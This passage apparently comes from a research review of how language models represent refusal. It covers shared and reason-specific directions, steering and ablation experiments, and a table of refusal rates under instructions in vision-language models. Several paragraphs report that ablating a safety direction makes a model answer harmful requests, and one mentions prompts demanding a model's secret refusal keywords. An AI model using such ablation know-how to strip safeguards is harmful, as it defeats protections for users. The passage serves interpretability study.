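From these results and a study of the later layers, Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing through a shared mechanism and then specifies the grounds. They measured how far each kind of refusal extends along the specific part of the knowledge direction in the final layer. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network, but in the last few layers the value for knowledge refusals rose and the value for safety refusals fell.

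The opposite signs follow from the definition. If a and b are the two directions scaled to length one, the specific part of a is (a − b)/2 and that of b is (b − a)/2. Son and colleagues therefore have a single axis from safety to knowledge rather than two separate components, and the two kinds of refusal must end up on opposite sides of it in the final layer. The late timing is an empirical finding, and it persisted when they took the axis from other layers. But activations usually grow longer with depth, and the measurements don't correct for this, so a difference present all along could appear to emerge late.

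Son and colleagues' vocabulary results fit their account better. They used the logit lens to translate the final-layer directions into the words they make more likely. The common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". This suggests that the late layers select the words that express the reason for refusing, but it doesn't show that the model determines the reason only after deciding to refuse. A model must detect that a name is unfamiliar or a request harmful before that can lead it to refuse, and Zhao and colleagues could often detect harmfulness earlier in the prompt, at the last instruction token.

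To test behaviour, Son and colleagues added each direction to the activations on control requests. Both directions increased refusals, strongly in the further-trained Llama and only slightly in the further-trained Gemma. In a printed example, adding the specific parts also changed the stated reason. They didn't ablate either direction to see whether refusals stopped. They ablated attention components that contribute to the specific axis, but measured the effect on the axis, not on refusals. The shared commitment is therefore a plausible description of the geometry, but whether both kinds of refusal need it is still untested.

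If the account also covered orders, an order to refuse would feed into the same commitment, and later layers would supply a suitable reason. Ablating the shared component should then end instructed refusals too. Wang and colleagues saw little such effect when they ablated a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. This counts against extending the account to orders, unless that direction missed much of the shared component.

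### Changing the instructed grounds

An instruction can also name the grounds for refusal. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) varied only the instruction given with each image and question. They tested three models that take both images and text on 900 benign questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image. One instruction told the model to refuse if the image lacked evidence, another to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally, and a third to refuse anything that should not be answered. The table gives the percentage of questions refused when the instruction came before the question.

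| Instruction | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.7 |
| Refuse if evidence is lacking | 40.9 | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| Refuse if harmful, otherwise answer | 27.1 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| Refuse if it should not be answered | 55.3 | 57.4 | 56.2 |

The reasons the models gave for refusing mostly didn't come from the instruction. Under the third instruction, which gives no grounds for refusing, 67% to 78% of the refusals still cited missing evidence or a similar fault in the question. The harm instruction nearly doubled refusals in the smallest model, but only 12 of its 900 replies gave safety as the reason. An instruction can evidently make a model more likely to refuse even when the stated reason comes from the question. In that case, the reply doesn't reliably show what triggered the refusal.

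Moving the evidence instruction after the question also changed the refusal rate, lowering it by about 8 percentage points in both InternVL models and raising it by 15 in Qwen. Across all the instructions, the move switched between 14% and 24% of questions from answer to refusal or back. Wang and colleagues' results could therefore depend a good deal on where the order to refuse was placed, which is unknown.

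Suresh and colleagues computed one direction per model from the questions it refused and the questions it answered when given no instruction. They then added this direction to the model's activations, with no instruction and with each instruction in both positions. Refusals rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1 to 15 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 20. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels, which they tried in two of the seven conditions, had no such effect. None of the models refused a plain request to describe an image, so adding the direction didn't make them refuse everything.

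Adding a direction computed from uninstructed refusals therefore also increases refusals under instructions. In Qwen, it raised refusals by 5 points with no instruction and by 11 points under the general instruction. This could happen if both kinds of refusal use the same component, or if the added direction causes refusal through a separate mechanism. Suresh and colleagues didn't ablate the direction or compute one for each instructed reason, so the study shows how the grounds for refusal change behaviour but not how they change activations.

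### One shared component or several mechanisms

These results fit a mixture of shared refusal and separate grounds better than either alone. If missing knowledge replaces the order to refuse in the first section's toy example, ablating the safety direction again removes only part of the refusal of an unanswerable question. Whether the model still refuses depends on its threshold, which could explain why the same kind of ablation ends a quarter of one model's inability refusals and three quarters of another's.

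Ablating a safety direction also ends many refusals of other kinds, which would be hard to explain if the mechanisms were entirely separate. The ablation might do this by making the model generally more compliant, but removing just any direction isn't enough, since ablating most of the category directions in Gemma changed almost nothing. A single direction that contained only refusal couldn't explain why adding different directions changes the reason the model gives for refusing.

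Refusals for lack of permission have received less attention. A small informal experiment on Llama 2 Chat 7B compared a direction for safety requests with one for policy requests, such as demands to disclose the model's secret refusal keywords. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.35, and ablating the safety direction made the model answer harmful requests but not the policy ones. This result is only suggestive because the prompts were handwritten, the directions came from different layers, and a model may have no secret keywords to disclose.

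As with these other kinds of refusal, adding a direction easily causes instructed refusal, but ablating a safety direction doesn't reliably stop it. Instructed refusal seems to resist ablation more than most of the others do. The method may explain part of this difference, because Wang and colleagues ablated only the middle third of the layers, while the tests on the 11 categories covered every layer.

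But the instructed case is more informative because it rules out lack of knowledge as the cause of a persistent refusal. A model ordered not to explain nuclear fission is able to explain it, so if it keeps declining, something else must be sustaining the refusal. When a model keeps declining to give a fictional character's phone number, it may have no number to give.
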